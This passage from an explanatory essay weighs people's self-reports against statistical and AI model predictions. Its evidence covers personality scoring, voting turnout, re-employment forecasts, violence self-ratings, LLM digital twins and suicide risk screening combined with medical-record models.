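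It also doesn't settle much if the woman reads her profile and recognises herself. Matšenas and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot's profile and the questionnaire's profile equally accurate on average, at about 4 out of 5, although the two sets of scores correlated only moderately. The chats also consisted largely of self-report. For example, one question asked whether, after an exhausting day, the participant would rather be alone or call a friend. A disagreement between the chatbot's score and the questionnaire's is therefore a conflict between two sets of the participant's own answers.

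Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, come closer to an independent test. Seven language models scored personality from people's streams of thought and daily video diaries. The models' average scores agreed with self-ratings at least as closely as established benchmarks, such as the usual agreement between self-ratings and ratings by people who know the person. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

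The study, of just over 160 people, did not test AI against the judgments of friends or family. The University of Michigan's account of it, *Say what’s on your mind*, explains this further down but opens by suggesting that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. It adds that researchers don't yet know whether AI could predict major outcomes in relationships, education, health or careers better than self-reports do. A company would need evidence that its model can do this before it could tell the woman that the model knows her better than she knows herself.

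### Noise in the questionnaire limits the match

Random error in questionnaire scores can lower their correlation with a model's predictions. A person may misread an item or hesitate between "agree" and "neither", and she would score a little differently next week. A questionnaire's *reliability* is the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error. Even a model that predicted everyone's underlying trait exactly could not predict the random error, so its correlation with the scores could be no higher than the square root of the reliability.

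The ten-item questionnaires in the table have only two items per trait, which makes them noisy. In Zhu and colleagues' 2026 study, the usual estimate of reliability was 0.69 for conscientiousness and 0.43 for openness, so the highest achievable correlations were about 0.83 and 0.65. The fine-tuned model reached 0.72 for conscientiousness, which is close to the limit, but its correlations for openness were slightly negative in both training runs, and noise of that size can't explain this.

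Researchers often correct for the noise by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of the reliability. For extraversion, Marengo and colleagues had a raw correlation of 0.23 and a reliability of 0.70, which gives 0.23 / 0.84, or about 0.27. The raw figure measures how well the ratings predict the woman's answers, while the corrected one estimates how well they track the trait behind those answers, assuming the errors are random. It's worth checking which figure a paper reports, because Marengo and colleagues' abstract lists the corrected correlations without labelling them.

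A model trained on noisy human ratings can also come closer to the raters' shared judgment than a single rater does. *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* describes models that researchers trained on human ratings of applicants' essays instead of on self-reports. The models did best on the qualities that the raters judged most consistently. The scores of the model trained on admissions officers' ratings correlated with an officer's ratings at 0.60, while two officers' ratings of the same essays correlated at only 0.28. Officers make different errors, and training on many essays averages them out.

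The same thing could happen with self-reports, which is the best argument against counting every mismatch as the model's error. Suppose a short questionnaire has a reliability of 0.5, so its scores correlate with the underlying trait at √0.5, or 0.71. A model that correlated with those scores at 0.6 would correlate with the trait at 0.6 / 0.71, or 0.85, so it would measure the trait better than the questionnaire it was trained on. This happens when the model's correlation with the questionnaire is higher than the questionnaire's reliability.

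Few of the models here meet that condition. Marengo and colleagues' 0.23 for extraversion is far below 0.70, and the correlation of 0.56 is well below the reliability of a 100-item questionnaire. The fine-tuned model's 0.72 for conscientiousness just exceeds the two-item scale's reliability of 0.69. However, that figure comes from about 100 test participants from five different groups, including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis. The transcripts often reveal which group a speaker belongs to, so the model may partly have learned each group's average. *From direct scoring to cue integration* warns more generally that a model can pick up patterns that correlate with personality scores for reasons unrelated to personality. In any case, the simplest way to improve a noisy two-item scale is to ask more questions.

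### Errors that training does not remove

Averaging removes random errors, but not errors that similar people share. Idani lists several objections to questionnaires. Job applicants have an incentive to present themselves well, people remember some events better than others, and their mood on the day affects their answers. People also compare themselves with their own social circle instead of the general population, which psychologists call the reference-group effect.

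Mood on the day varies from one volunteer to the next, so its effect mostly averages out, but the reference-group effect may not. Suppose that people who work in sales compare themselves with their talkative colleagues and describe themselves as reserved, while librarians with the same habits call themselves outgoing. An equation fitted to their answers will lower the extraversion score of anyone who Likes pages about selling. Its predictions will then agree with the salespeople's mistaken answers instead of correcting them.

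Flattering answers are a more mixed case. If the volunteers all overstated their conscientiousness equally, the model's scores would also be too high. But myPersonality, the app behind much of this research, gave users feedback on their results, and someone who takes a test to learn about herself has less reason to exaggerate than someone who wants a job. An employer could treat a low prediction from such a model as a reason to look again at an applicant's flattering answers, but an interval of 1.4 standard deviations either way is too wide to justify much more.

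Digital traces can also be distorted, because people manage how they appear online. *Human and Computer Personality Prediction From Digital Footprints* mentions distortions ranging from simple self-enhancement to identity fraud. Research described in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods* suggests that active users of social networks come across as more open, conscientious and extraverted online than offline, perhaps because some introverts use the networks to make up for a quieter social life. The woman could be the opposite, lively at parties but rarely posting. The model would then be wrong about how outgoing she is, even though it was right about how she behaves on Facebook.

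*Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being* builds on this possibility. The study compared people's questionnaire answers with the personality that Youyou and colleagues' method predicted from their Likes, and treated a large gap as a sign that a person presents herself online differently from how she sees herself. A company might take the same gap as proof that she doesn't know herself, and the size of the gap can't show which interpretation is right.

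Platforms and habits also change. The myPersonality data date from 2007 to 2012. Marengo and colleagues' Italian volunteers posted an average of 59 times in one year and 35 times in the next. The researchers collected those posts through a channel that Facebook still left open in 2018. Not posting may have suggested introversion when posting was common, but it may now mean only that someone has moved to another app.

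Some links between traits and Likes seem to last. Marengo and Settanni (2024), in *Examining the Postdictive Validity of Self-Report Big Five Personality Traits*, compared 601 people's questionnaire scores with their Likes from up to ten years earlier. More conscientious people had consistently Liked fewer leisure and entertainment pages. But even if a trait stays linked to a type of interest, an equation with fixed weights for particular pages may become less accurate. Developers can check by giving the questionnaire to a new sample of current users and comparing their answers with the equation's predictions, which again makes self-report the standard.

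## Compare track records: people and models predicting the same behaviour

A model trained on questionnaire scores can't show that people misjudge themselves, because its predictions are judged against their own answers. Behaviour can provide a different standard. A person and a model can both forecast whether the person will vote, find a job or repay a loan, and both forecasts can be checked against records.

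A fair comparison requires people's forecasts of themselves and the model's forecasts to cover the same event, period and people, and the record of what happened should come from neither source. The forecasts should also take the same form. A borrower who may only answer yes or no can't tell the lender that she is 90% sure, so a model that gives percentages has an advantage. The two forecasts must also be independent, so she can't have seen the model's before making her own. Few studies meet all of these conditions, and some of the best known involve no model and instead compare people's forecasts of their own behaviour with their forecasts of other people's.

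### Overpredicting one's own good behaviour

The psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity drive, and what percentage of their fellow students would. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports that 83% of the students expected to buy one, but that the students predicted only 56% of their peers would. The actual figure was 43%, so at most about half of the students who expected to buy a daffodil (43 out of every 83) did.

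The students overestimated themselves by 40 percentage points and their peers by 13. In a laboratory game in which each player could cooperate with a partner or betray them, 84% of players said they would cooperate. The players guessed that 64% of others would, and 61% did. People seem to know roughly how often others behave decently, but they don't apply that knowledge when predicting their own behaviour.

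People also leave out the effect of circumstances when they predict their own behaviour. Nisbett and Wilson described people who denied that other witnesses would affect whether they helped someone. Dunning's laboratory tested this by having a research assistant spill a box of jigsaw pieces. Students said they would be about 90% likely to help, whether they were alone or in a group of three. They predicted that 72% of other people would help when alone and 50% in a group. In the experiment, 50% helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students' guesses about others were far too high, but they were nearly right about the size of the drop.

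Self-predictions can be useful despite overestimates like these. If everyone overstates their chances by the same amount, the people who sound most certain may still be the most likely to act, and a pollster or lender can subtract the excess. Correlation tests this because it ignores a constant overstatement. In one of Dunning's voting studies, students' predictions of whether they would vote had a correlation of 0.51 with whether they did. Predictions by other students, who had only five pieces of information about each person's view of the election, had a correlation of 0.48.

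That is a very small advantage for someone with a lifetime's knowledge of herself. But the five pieces of information, such as her interest in the election, were also a kind of self-report, so the study gives no reason to stop asking people about themselves. It suggests that a stranger can use a few of a person's answers to predict her behaviour about as well as she can from everything she knows.

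Dunning advises asking what other people would do in the same situation, or letting someone who knows a little about you make the forecast. A statistical model is one way to do this, because it starts from what similar people did. But his examples are mostly admirable acts, which people have an obvious reason to be hopeful about. The overestimates also vary by culture. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away many fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted. Repaying a loan is also admirable, so a lender has some reason to expect borrowers to be optimistic, but it would need its own records to know how optimistic.

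### Voters' predictions against voting records

Elections allow a larger test because American states publish who voted. In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased*, Rogers and Aida (2013) matched 29,403 interviews from three elections to these records. In the 2008 presidential election, 87% of the people who had called themselves almost certain to vote did so, as did 55% of the 201 people who had said they would not vote.

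People's past voting predicted turnout better than their own predictions did. In models that also included age and gender, self-predictions accounted for 4.0% of the variation in 2008 turnout, votes in the two previous general elections for 10.8%, and both together for 12.3%. The order was the same in a 2009 New Jersey election and a 2011 Wisconsin recall election. The Wisconsin figures were 13.6%, 18.1% and 22.1%.

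These averages don't show whether a person's statement or her voting record was right when the two conflicted. But Rogers and Aida also break turnout down by past voting, so we can pick out the people whose statements contradicted their records.

| Election | Turnout in the whole sample | Said they would vote, had voted in neither earlier election | Said they would not vote, had voted in both |
|---|---|---|---|
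| 2008 presidential | 84% | 65% voted | 76% voted |
| 2009 New Jersey | 42% | 40% voted | 66% voted |
| 2011 Wisconsin recall | 75% | 56% voted | 82% voted |

Regular voters who said they would stay at home were mostly wrong in all three elections, though there were only about 70 to 120 of them in each. People who said they would vote but had no recent record of voting were mostly right in 2008 and in Wisconsin, and mostly wrong in New Jersey. Always trusting the record would therefore have given the wrong prediction for most of the 863 such people in 2008. The base rate explains part of this, because when 84% of a sample votes, any prediction that someone will vote is likely to be right.

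People's stated intentions helped predict whether they would vote, even among people with the same voting record. Among those who had voted in neither earlier election, turnout in 2008 was 65% for people who said they were almost certain to vote and 32% for people who said they wouldn't.

The New Jersey figures need some caution. The interviewers phoned Black and Hispanic voters who had turned out in 2008 but not in 2006, and opened by saying they were calling to encourage people to vote, which makes it hard to say you won't. Of those who said they would vote, 54% didn't.

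Rogers and Aida tested whether people predict badly because they forget their own past. In Wisconsin, 80% correctly recalled whether they had voted that April, the most useful fact for predicting their future behaviour. Interviewers asked a random half of the sample about April before asking for a prediction, and the other half afterwards. The reminder made no difference, with 80.4% and 80.3% of predictions correct. Predictions also didn't become more accurate as the 2008 election came nearer. Rogers and Aida suggest that people may treat their present situation as special and give too little weight to what usually happens, which fits Dunning's results. But some who said they wouldn't vote may only have been expressing disgust with politics.

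A yes-or-no answer also leaves out information that a listener can pick up. Rogers reports in *Unacquainted Callers Can Predict Which Citizens Will Vote* that campaign callers could tell which of the people promising to vote were likely to do it. Those whom callers rated "100% likely to vote" were twice as likely to turn out as those whom callers rated unlikely. A second study traced the callers' success to nonverbal signs of uncertainty and deception. Because a database records a firm "yes" and a hesitant one the same way, there is good reason to ask people how sure they are.

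### Jobseekers, caseworkers and an algorithm

The closest thing to a fair comparison between people and a machine-learning model comes from German employment agencies. *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 1,158 people who had been out of work for about four to six weeks. Interviewers asked each person to estimate, as a percentage, their chance of finding a job in the next six months. Caseworkers had separately recorded whether they expected each person to find work within six months.

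The model was a *random forest*, which averages the results of many decision trees. It used administrative data on things like education and past employment, and the researchers trained it on people who had lost their jobs a year earlier. The outcome came from social security records.

If any forecast above 50% counts as a "yes", the model was right about 64.7% of the jobseekers. The jobseekers were right 63.0% of the time and the caseworkers 59.7%. The differences were not statistically significant. None of these rates is very high, since 53% of the jobseekers found a job and predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right that often.

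The jobseekers were the most optimistic, with almost 80% expecting to find work and 48% putting their chance at 100%. The model was also too optimistic, predicting that 67% would find work. The caseworkers predicted 53%, almost exactly the actual share, but they were the worst at identifying which people would find work. Their errors about individuals largely cancelled out in the total.

These figures let us estimate how often the model was right when it disagreed with a jobseeker. They gave the same answer in about 70% of cases, so they disagreed in about 30%, and in each disagreement exactly one of them was right. The model was right 1.7 percentage points more often overall, and this lead can only have come from the disagreements. So in every 100 cases, the model was right in about 15.9 of the 30 disagreements and the jobseeker in about 14.1. Always siding with the model would have been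 right in about 53% of disagreements, barely better than a coin toss.

When the jobseeker and the model agreed, they were right about 70% of the time. The best way van den Berg and colleagues found to combine the forecasts was to predict a job only if both did, which was right in 66.2% of cases. By the same arithmetic, about 58% of the people on whom they disagreed had not found work in time. The gain is small, and the researchers derived the rule from the same people they tested it on, so it may not work as well for other jobseekers.

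There is firmer evidence that the jobseekers knew things their files didn't contain. The model's forecast accounted for 8.4% of the variation in who found work. Adding the jobseekers' own forecasts raised this to 13.0%, while adding the caseworkers' forecasts instead raised it only to 10.2%. This is a good reason to ask people for their own forecasts, even if the agency already has a slightly more accurate model.

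The comparison favoured the model in some ways. The social security records cover only certain jobs, so a woman who predicted that she would find work and then became self-employed counted as wrong. The model was trained on outcomes defined the same way, while the jobseekers heard only the words "get a job". Van den Berg and colleagues think cases like hers were rare. The jobseekers could answer freely, because an independent company ran the interviews and promised confidentiality. The researchers advise agencies against having caseworkers ask the question, since people might then say what they thought would help them.

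The choice of source also depends on which mistake is worse. The jobseekers made the fewest wrong predictions about people who went on to find work, which matters to an agency that doesn't want to send such people on expensive courses they don't need. The caseworkers made the fewest mistakes of the other kind, predicting work for people who stayed unemployed.

### When people's own ratings do better

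*The Utility of Patients' Self-Perceptions of Violence Risk* (2013), a small study, found that people can predict their own behaviour well even when an honest answer reflects badly on them. Interviewers asked 86 psychiatric inpatients at high risk of violence to rate, from 0 to 5, how concerned a therapist should be that they might be violent in the next two months. The interviewers also scored each patient on two brief risk tools, both based on data from hundreds of psychiatric patients.

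For serious violence, the patients' own ratings had an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.66 and 0.59 for the tools. Adding the ratings to the tools improved the prediction, but adding the tools to the ratings did not. (The study also cites work in which psychiatric inpatients predicted their own self-harm about as well as suicide risk tools do.)

The result is fragile because the researchers could reinterview only 63 of the patients, of whom 10 had been seriously violent. With so few, ranking a single violent patient differently can move the AUC by up to 0.1, more than the gap between the patients' ratings and the better tool. The patients were also the main source on whether they had been violent, along with treatment records, so the outcome was not independent of the forecast. The researchers answer that friends and relatives rarely know of violence that patients don't report, and cite a figure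 of 4%. That suggests the researchers missed few incidents, but a patient who played down his temper in hospital might also play down a fight afterwards.

How the interviewers asked may have mattered as much as whom they asked. Before asking for the rating, they talked with each patient about recent fights, living arrangements, relationships and anger, so that the patient had specific situations in mind. The researchers doubt that a stranger who asked without this conversation would get such good answers. They also don't know whether patients would be as frank if a high rating could keep them in hospital longer.

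The AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't penalise general optimism. The same group of people can be badly wrong about how many of them will act well, as Dunning's students were, and still be fairly good at saying which of them are more dangerous, as these patients were.

A larger body of research on offenders addresses a similar question. Walters (2006), in *Risk-Appraisal Versus Self-Report in the Prediction of Criminal Justice Outcomes*, pooled 22 studies that followed offenders over time and compared how well risk tools and self-report questionnaires predicted their behaviour. The two predicted conduct in prison about equally well. The tools were modestly better at predicting reoffending, but this advantage disappeared when the comparison included only questionnaires whose content was relevant to crime. Adding either method to the other also improved predictions. Walters had a stake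 in both methods, having helped to develop one of the five tools and one of the questionnaires.

But these questionnaires generally ask about things like attitudes to crime and habits of thought, not whether offenders think they will reoffend, and a scoring formula turns the answers into a prediction. An offender could be sure that he will stay out of trouble and still get a high-risk score from his own honest answers. The studies therefore support using what offenders say as data, which Grove and Meehl would have accepted, but they don't show that offenders are good at forecasting their own behaviour.

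### Language models that answer as a particular person

Language models have made a different contest possible, in which the model predicts how a particular person will answer many questions. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer a long social survey as that person would. The participants took the same survey twice, two weeks apart.

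Park and colleagues asked the questions twice because people don't always give the same answer. On average, participants repeated their earlier answer on about 81% of the questions, and the model matched their answers on about 69%. Park and colleagues divide the second figure by the first and report a score of 0.85, meaning the model reproduced participants' answers 85% as well as the participants did themselves.

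Survey answers are partly random, and no model can predict the random part. Without the repeat survey, every mismatch would look like the model's mistake. A mismatch is much stronger evidence against the model when the person always answers that question the same way. A person's own consistency is therefore a better standard for the model than 100% agreement.

A person's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on how accurately a model can predict her answers, however. If she says "agree" on a random 80% of occasions and "neither" on the rest, two of her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A model that always answered "agree" would match her 80% of the time, but it couldn't predict when she would say "neither".

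In a dispute, the raw figures are more useful than the ratio. A person's answer from two weeks ago matched her present one 81% of the time, and the model's matched it 69%. If her answer to a question is already on record, it is therefore a better guide than the simulation. The simulation is useful for questions that nobody has asked her.

Much of the model's accuracy also comes from patterns in what people like her tend to say. When the researchers replaced each person's interview with only basic demographic facts, the model still scored 0.71. Predicting the typical answer can produce high agreement without showing how one person differs from another. In the same way, predicting "will repay" for all 100 borrowers was right for the 88 who repaid and wrong for the 12 who defaulted.

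Correlation across people exposes this weakness, and later tests that used it gave worse results. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*, built "digital twins" of people from their answers to many earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, the twins' answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did. Newer language models may do better, but a company that wants to overrule a customer based on her digital twin should first show how well its twins distinguish one customer from another.

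### Record the person's answer before showing the prediction

All of these comparisons assume that people answer without knowing what the model predicted. If someone has seen a prediction about herself, her answer may be partly a response to it.

In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia*, Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave people with insomnia a wrist device and false reports of how well they had slept. Those told they had slept badly reported feeling worse during the day than those told they had slept well. In *On Being Told How We Feel*, Hollis and colleagues (2018) found a similar effect with a device that supposedly measured emotion, whose false readings influenced how people judged their own feelings. In both studies, people's reports shifted towards readings that contained no real information. If an app collected such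 reports after showing people its readings, its developers could mistake the agreement for proof that the readings were accurate.

The same thing can happen with a loan. Suppose a borrower privately thinks she has a 2% chance of defaulting, sees that the lender's estimate is 12%, and then says 8% because she assumes the lender knows what it is doing. The gap has shrunk from ten points to four, though neither side has learned anything about her finances. If the lender later averages her 8% with its own 12%, it will be counting its own estimate twice. Another borrower might take offence and say 0%, which would be no more useful.

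Asking people for a forecast can also change their behaviour. In some experiments, people who predicted that they would do something worthwhile became more likely to do it. Their self-predictions will therefore look more accurate than they would if asking had no effect. To measure the effect, a lender has to leave the question out for a random group of borrowers and compare their repayment rate with that of the borrowers it asked.

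The lender can avoid most of these problems by putting the question on the application form. It can define default, ask for a percentage, and store the dated answer before it runs the model. It should keep that answer out of the model's inputs until it has compared the two records. If the borrower has already seen the 12%, her revised percentage is weaker evidence, but the lender can still ask what she knows that isn't in her file. A signed contract for a better-paid job is equally good evidence whether she produces it before or after seeing the score.

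## Calculate what one disagreement shows: suicide risk tools

How seriously to take one disagreement depends less on an overall track record than on how often the outcome occurs among people whose answer and prediction conflict in the same way. About half of the German jobseekers found work, and siding with the model in a disagreement was right only slightly more than half the time. When an outcome is rare, a disagreement can be quite informative even though the outcome almost never follows.

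When hospitals in the United States screen for suicide risk, a patient's answers can contradict a model's prediction. Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain, a nurse asks her a few questions about suicidal thoughts, and she answers no to all of them. A model that uses her medical records puts her in the top quarter for risk. The staff have to decide what, if anything, they can conclude from her answers and the model's score together.

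### Patients' answers and patients' records

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) compared three sources of information about 1,818 adults who came to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital in psychiatric distress. The treating clinician rated each patient's chance of attempting suicide within one month and within six months. The patient spent about 25 minutes on a tablet, answering 67 to 97 questions on topics such as past suicidal thoughts, symptoms and traumatic events, and taking two short reaction-time tests. An algorithm computed a risk score from the patient's earlier medical records. The researchers built prediction models using data from 70% of the patients and tested them on the other 30%.

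| Information used | AUC, one month | AUC, six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Medical records | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Records and clinician | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Patient's answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Answers and records | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The one-month gap between the patients' answers and their records is small, given standard errors of 0.04 and 0.05. The six-month gap is more convincing. The other sources added little to the answers. The researchers didn't need all the questions either, since 20 of them plus the records gave AUCs of 0.77 and 0.78.

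As with the offenders' questionnaires, a formula turned the answers into a prediction, so these figures don't show that patients are good at forecasting their own behaviour. An attempt counted if it appeared in the medical records or if the patient reported it in a follow-up survey. People who are open about their past on a tablet are probably also open in a survey, which favours the answers over the records as predictors. About a third or more of the patients missed each follow-up, and the researchers could only adjust for this statistically.

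The clinicians had a different handicap, because Nock and colleagues asked them how likely an attempt was if the patient went untreated, but checked their ratings against what happened to patients who may well have been treated. A clinician who correctly identified a patient in danger and arranged good care could look wrong.

A larger study took its outcomes only from diagnostic codes, so it didn't depend on who answered a survey. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022) analysed 120,398 visits to Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Nurses typically asked patients up to six questions in person about wishing to be dead, suicidal thoughts, plans and past behaviour. Meanwhile, a model computed a risk score from diagnoses, medications, earlier visits and the patient's neighbourhood, but staff didn't see the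 score.

For attempts within seven days, the patients' answers had an AUC of 0.84 and the records had 0.73. For attempts within 180 days, the two were nearly equal, at 0.77 and 0.76. According to Wilimitis and colleagues, this is because the questions pick up recent thoughts, which can change quickly, while the records reflect a person's underlying risk.

They also tried several ways of combining the two scores. For attempts within 30 days, the answers alone had an AUC of 0.82 and the records alone 0.73. A simple average of the scores reached 0.88. The best AUC, 0.89, came from a rule that used the patient's answers if she had disclosed any suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and her records if she had disclosed none. This rule also had the highest AUC for every other period they tested.

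At more than 95% of visits the patient disclosed nothing, so the answers were nearly useless for telling these patients apart. Yet about 63 of the 205 attempts within 30 days came after such visits. The rule works because it ranks these patients by their records and still ranks those who disclosed something by their answers.

Another rule, which took the higher of the two scores, gave exactly the same results as the answers alone. Apparently the score from the answers was always higher, so the records never affected the result. A hospital that wants to use the higher score should first check that both scores use the same scale.

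Even the combined scores produced mostly false alarms. Of the visits they ranked in the top 10% for risk, 1.3% to 1.4% were followed by a suicide attempt within 30 days. Some patients who screened positive may have received care that prevented an attempt, which would make their answers look less accurate than they were. The records score didn't have this disadvantage because nobody acted on it.

### When the patient answers no and the model flags her

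The figures for the patient with chest pain come from *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* (Goklish, Haroz and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 26,896 emergency visits by 7,897 adults, nearly all American Indian, at one Indian Health Service facility. Patients answered four yes-or-no questions, on paper or aloud, about recent suicidal thoughts and any past attempt. Any "yes" made the screen positive, and 824 visits (3.1%) had a positive screen. A suicide attempt or death by suicide followed 102 of all the visits (0.4%) within 90 days.

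The researchers then applied a model that used up to five years of each patient's records. They tested two cutoffs, one that flagged roughly the top 5% of scores as high risk and one that flagged the top 25% as medium or high risk. They also tested rules that flagged a patient if either the screen or the model did, and rules that required both. The table gives each rule's *sensitivity* (the share of the 102 visits it flagged) and its positive predictive value.

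| Rule | Sensitivity | Share of the other visits flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen positive | 17.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Model high | 42.9% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Model medium or high | 78.2% | 24.9% | 1.2% |
| Either: screen positive or model high | 47.8% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Either: screen positive or model medium or high | 79.5% | 25.8% | 1.2% |
| Both: screen positive and model high | 12.9% | 0.9% | 5.0% |
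| Both: screen positive and model medium or high | 16.4% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

The rules that require only one flag identify more of the people who go on to attempt suicide but also produce many more false alarms. Requiring both flags gives the highest positive predictive values but misses more than four in five of these people.

No row describes patients who screened negative and whom the model flagged, but we can find them by subtraction. With the looser cutoff, the "either" rule flagged 79.5% of the 102 visits with the outcome, or about 81. The screen alone flagged 17.8%, or about 18. The other 63 had a negative screen and a medium or high score. Of the 26,794 visits without the outcome, the "either" rule flagged about 6,910 and the screen alone about 800, which leaves 6,110. The share with the outcome is therefore

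63 / (63 + 6,110) ≈ 1.0%

The same method gives approximate figures for all four combinations.

| Screen | Model | Visits | Visits with an attempt or death within 90 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Medium or high | 550 | 17 | 3% |
| Positive | Low | 270 | 1 or 2 | 0.5% |
| Negative | Medium or high | 6,170 | 63 | 1% |
| Negative | Low | 19,900 | 21 | 0.1% |

Among patients who answer no, those the model flags have about ten times the risk of those it doesn't. Still, about 99 in 100 visits by these flagged patients were not followed by a recorded attempt or death.

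The 1% is an estimate of risk, and it doesn't show how many of these patients were honest. The model estimated what would happen over the next 90 days, while the questions covered the past few weeks and any earlier attempts. A patient could truthfully say that she had no suicidal thoughts and develop them a month later, and another could hide severe thoughts but never act on them.

The stricter cutoff picks out a smaller group of about 995 visits with a negative screen and a high score. An attempt or death followed about 31 of them, or 3%, slightly more than the 2.2% among all patients who screened positive. Behavioural health staff at this facility assess everyone who screens positive. Judging by these figures, they have at least as much reason to talk to a patient who answers no but has a high score.

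All these figures are rough. The published rates are averages over ten test groups, and only 55 people made the 102 visits, because some came several times before an attempt. The 95% confidence interval for the looser cutoff's sensitivity runs from 65% to 92%. Some attempts may also be missing from the records.

The model's inputs included patients' earlier screening answers and any suicidal thoughts already on record, which complicates comparing the model with the screen. When the model flags a patient who answers no, part of the conflict may be between what she said earlier and what she says today. Goklish and colleagues therefore treat the model's advantage as a sign of what a long medical history adds, rather than as a direct comparison with the screen.

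Nock and colleagues found the patients' answers more accurate than the records, and Goklish and colleagues found the reverse. How the patients were questioned may explain some of this. Nock's patients answered dozens of questions on a tablet, and people often disclose more to a computer than to a clinician. Goklish's patients answered only four questions, which nobody had validated for American Indian patients. Goklish and colleagues suggest that cultural differences in communication, or distrust of the health system, may have affected the answers. The four questions missed most of the people at risk, but that is weak evidence against self-report in general.

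### The same flag in a different group

Anyone with suitable data can do this calculation for another tool. It takes three numbers, all for people who gave the same answer. Let b be the share of them who have the outcome, s the share of those with the outcome whom the model flags, and f the share of those without it whom the model flags. The outcome rate among flagged people is then

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

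Among visits with a negative screen in Goklish and colleagues' data, b is about 0.32%, s is 75% and f is 23.5%, which gives 1.0% again. If b were 13%, roughly the share of Nock's patients who attempted suicide within a month, a flag with the same error rates would mean a risk of about 32%. The increase would come entirely from the outcome being more common, since the model would be no better at telling people apart.

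Nock and colleagues found a figure of about this size. Their one-month model, which used the records and 20 of the patients' answers, put 29% of the test patients in its highest-risk bands. Within a month, 31% of the patients in those bands had attempted suicide. Critics who quote positive predictive values below 1% and enthusiasts who quote values above 30% may be describing tools of similar quality used in very different groups.

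But the error rates don't always carry over to a new group. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested the same records model that Wilimitis and colleagues used, in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*. The model's AUC for suicide attempts was 0.84 in Vanderbilt's adult hospital, 0.70 in its emergency department and 0.54 in its psychiatric services. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so a psychiatric patient who disagrees with the model is disputing a score that did little better than guessing among patients like her.

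### Believing a disclosure and checking a denial

The most successful rule in Wilimitis and colleagues' study relies on the patient's answers when she discloses suicidal thoughts and checks her records when she doesn't. It makes sense to treat the two answers differently because a "yes" is more informative than a "no".

People have more reasons to hide suicidal thoughts than to invent them. Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, mention stigma and the fear of involuntary hospitalization. They also note that suicidal thoughts can come and go quickly, so a patient may have none when asked. According to *Characteristics Associated with Non-Disclosure of Suicidal Ideation in Adults*, 48% of adults with such thoughts had not told others about them.

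A disclosure is also a statement about the patient's present state of mind, and a model that estimates future attempts from old records can't show that she is mistaken about it. Her score may be low just because she has seldom seen a doctor. In Goklish and colleagues' data, about 270 visits had a positive screen and a low score. Only one or two had the outcome, too few for a reliable rate, but the "both" rule would have flagged none of these visits, even though the patients had disclosed suicidal thoughts or a past attempt. Goklish and colleagues think it would also be wrong to skip the questions for patients with low scores, since some would disclose something if asked.

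Staff can believe a patient who says she has suicidal thoughts, and offer her help, while expecting that she will survive. *Clinical characteristics and suicidal ideation as predictors of suicide* (Hayward, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports data on 1,000 referrals to a Scottish psychiatric service, where 76% of the emergency cases involved suicidal thoughts. Of all 3,045 patients whom the service assessed or considered over that period, two died by suicide during that episode of care. The paper also cites a synthesis of 29 studies in which 1.7% of patients with suicidal thoughts later died by suicide, over an average of nine years.

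Denials are easy to misread in the other direction. Hayward and colleagues conclude that the *negative predictive value* of a denial, the share of people denying suicidal thoughts who don't go on to die by suicide, is extremely low. They cite a study in which almost 80% of psychiatric inpatients who died by suicide had denied such thoughts in their last conversation about them. But that figure is the share of deaths that came after a denial, so it doesn't give the negative predictive value. With two deaths among 3,045 patients, nearly everyone who denied suicidal thoughts must have survived the episode. In Goklish and colleagues' study, 99.7% of visits with a negative screen were not followed by an attempt or death in the next 90 days.

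A "no" is mildly reassuring, but it isn't strong enough evidence to outweigh a high score. The outcome followed about 0.3% of visits with a negative screen and 2.2% of those with a positive one. Staff who treated a denial as a warning sign would misread it and penalise patients for giving the most common answer.

Sometimes a record contradicts a denial more directly than a prediction can, because it contains the patient's own earlier statement. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* reports 74 instances, among more than 23,000 hospital encounters, in which a young patient denied a past suicide attempt that the same patient had disclosed before. A nurse can ask the patient about the earlier disclosure. It may have been a misunderstanding, or the patient may not have wanted to discuss the attempt again.

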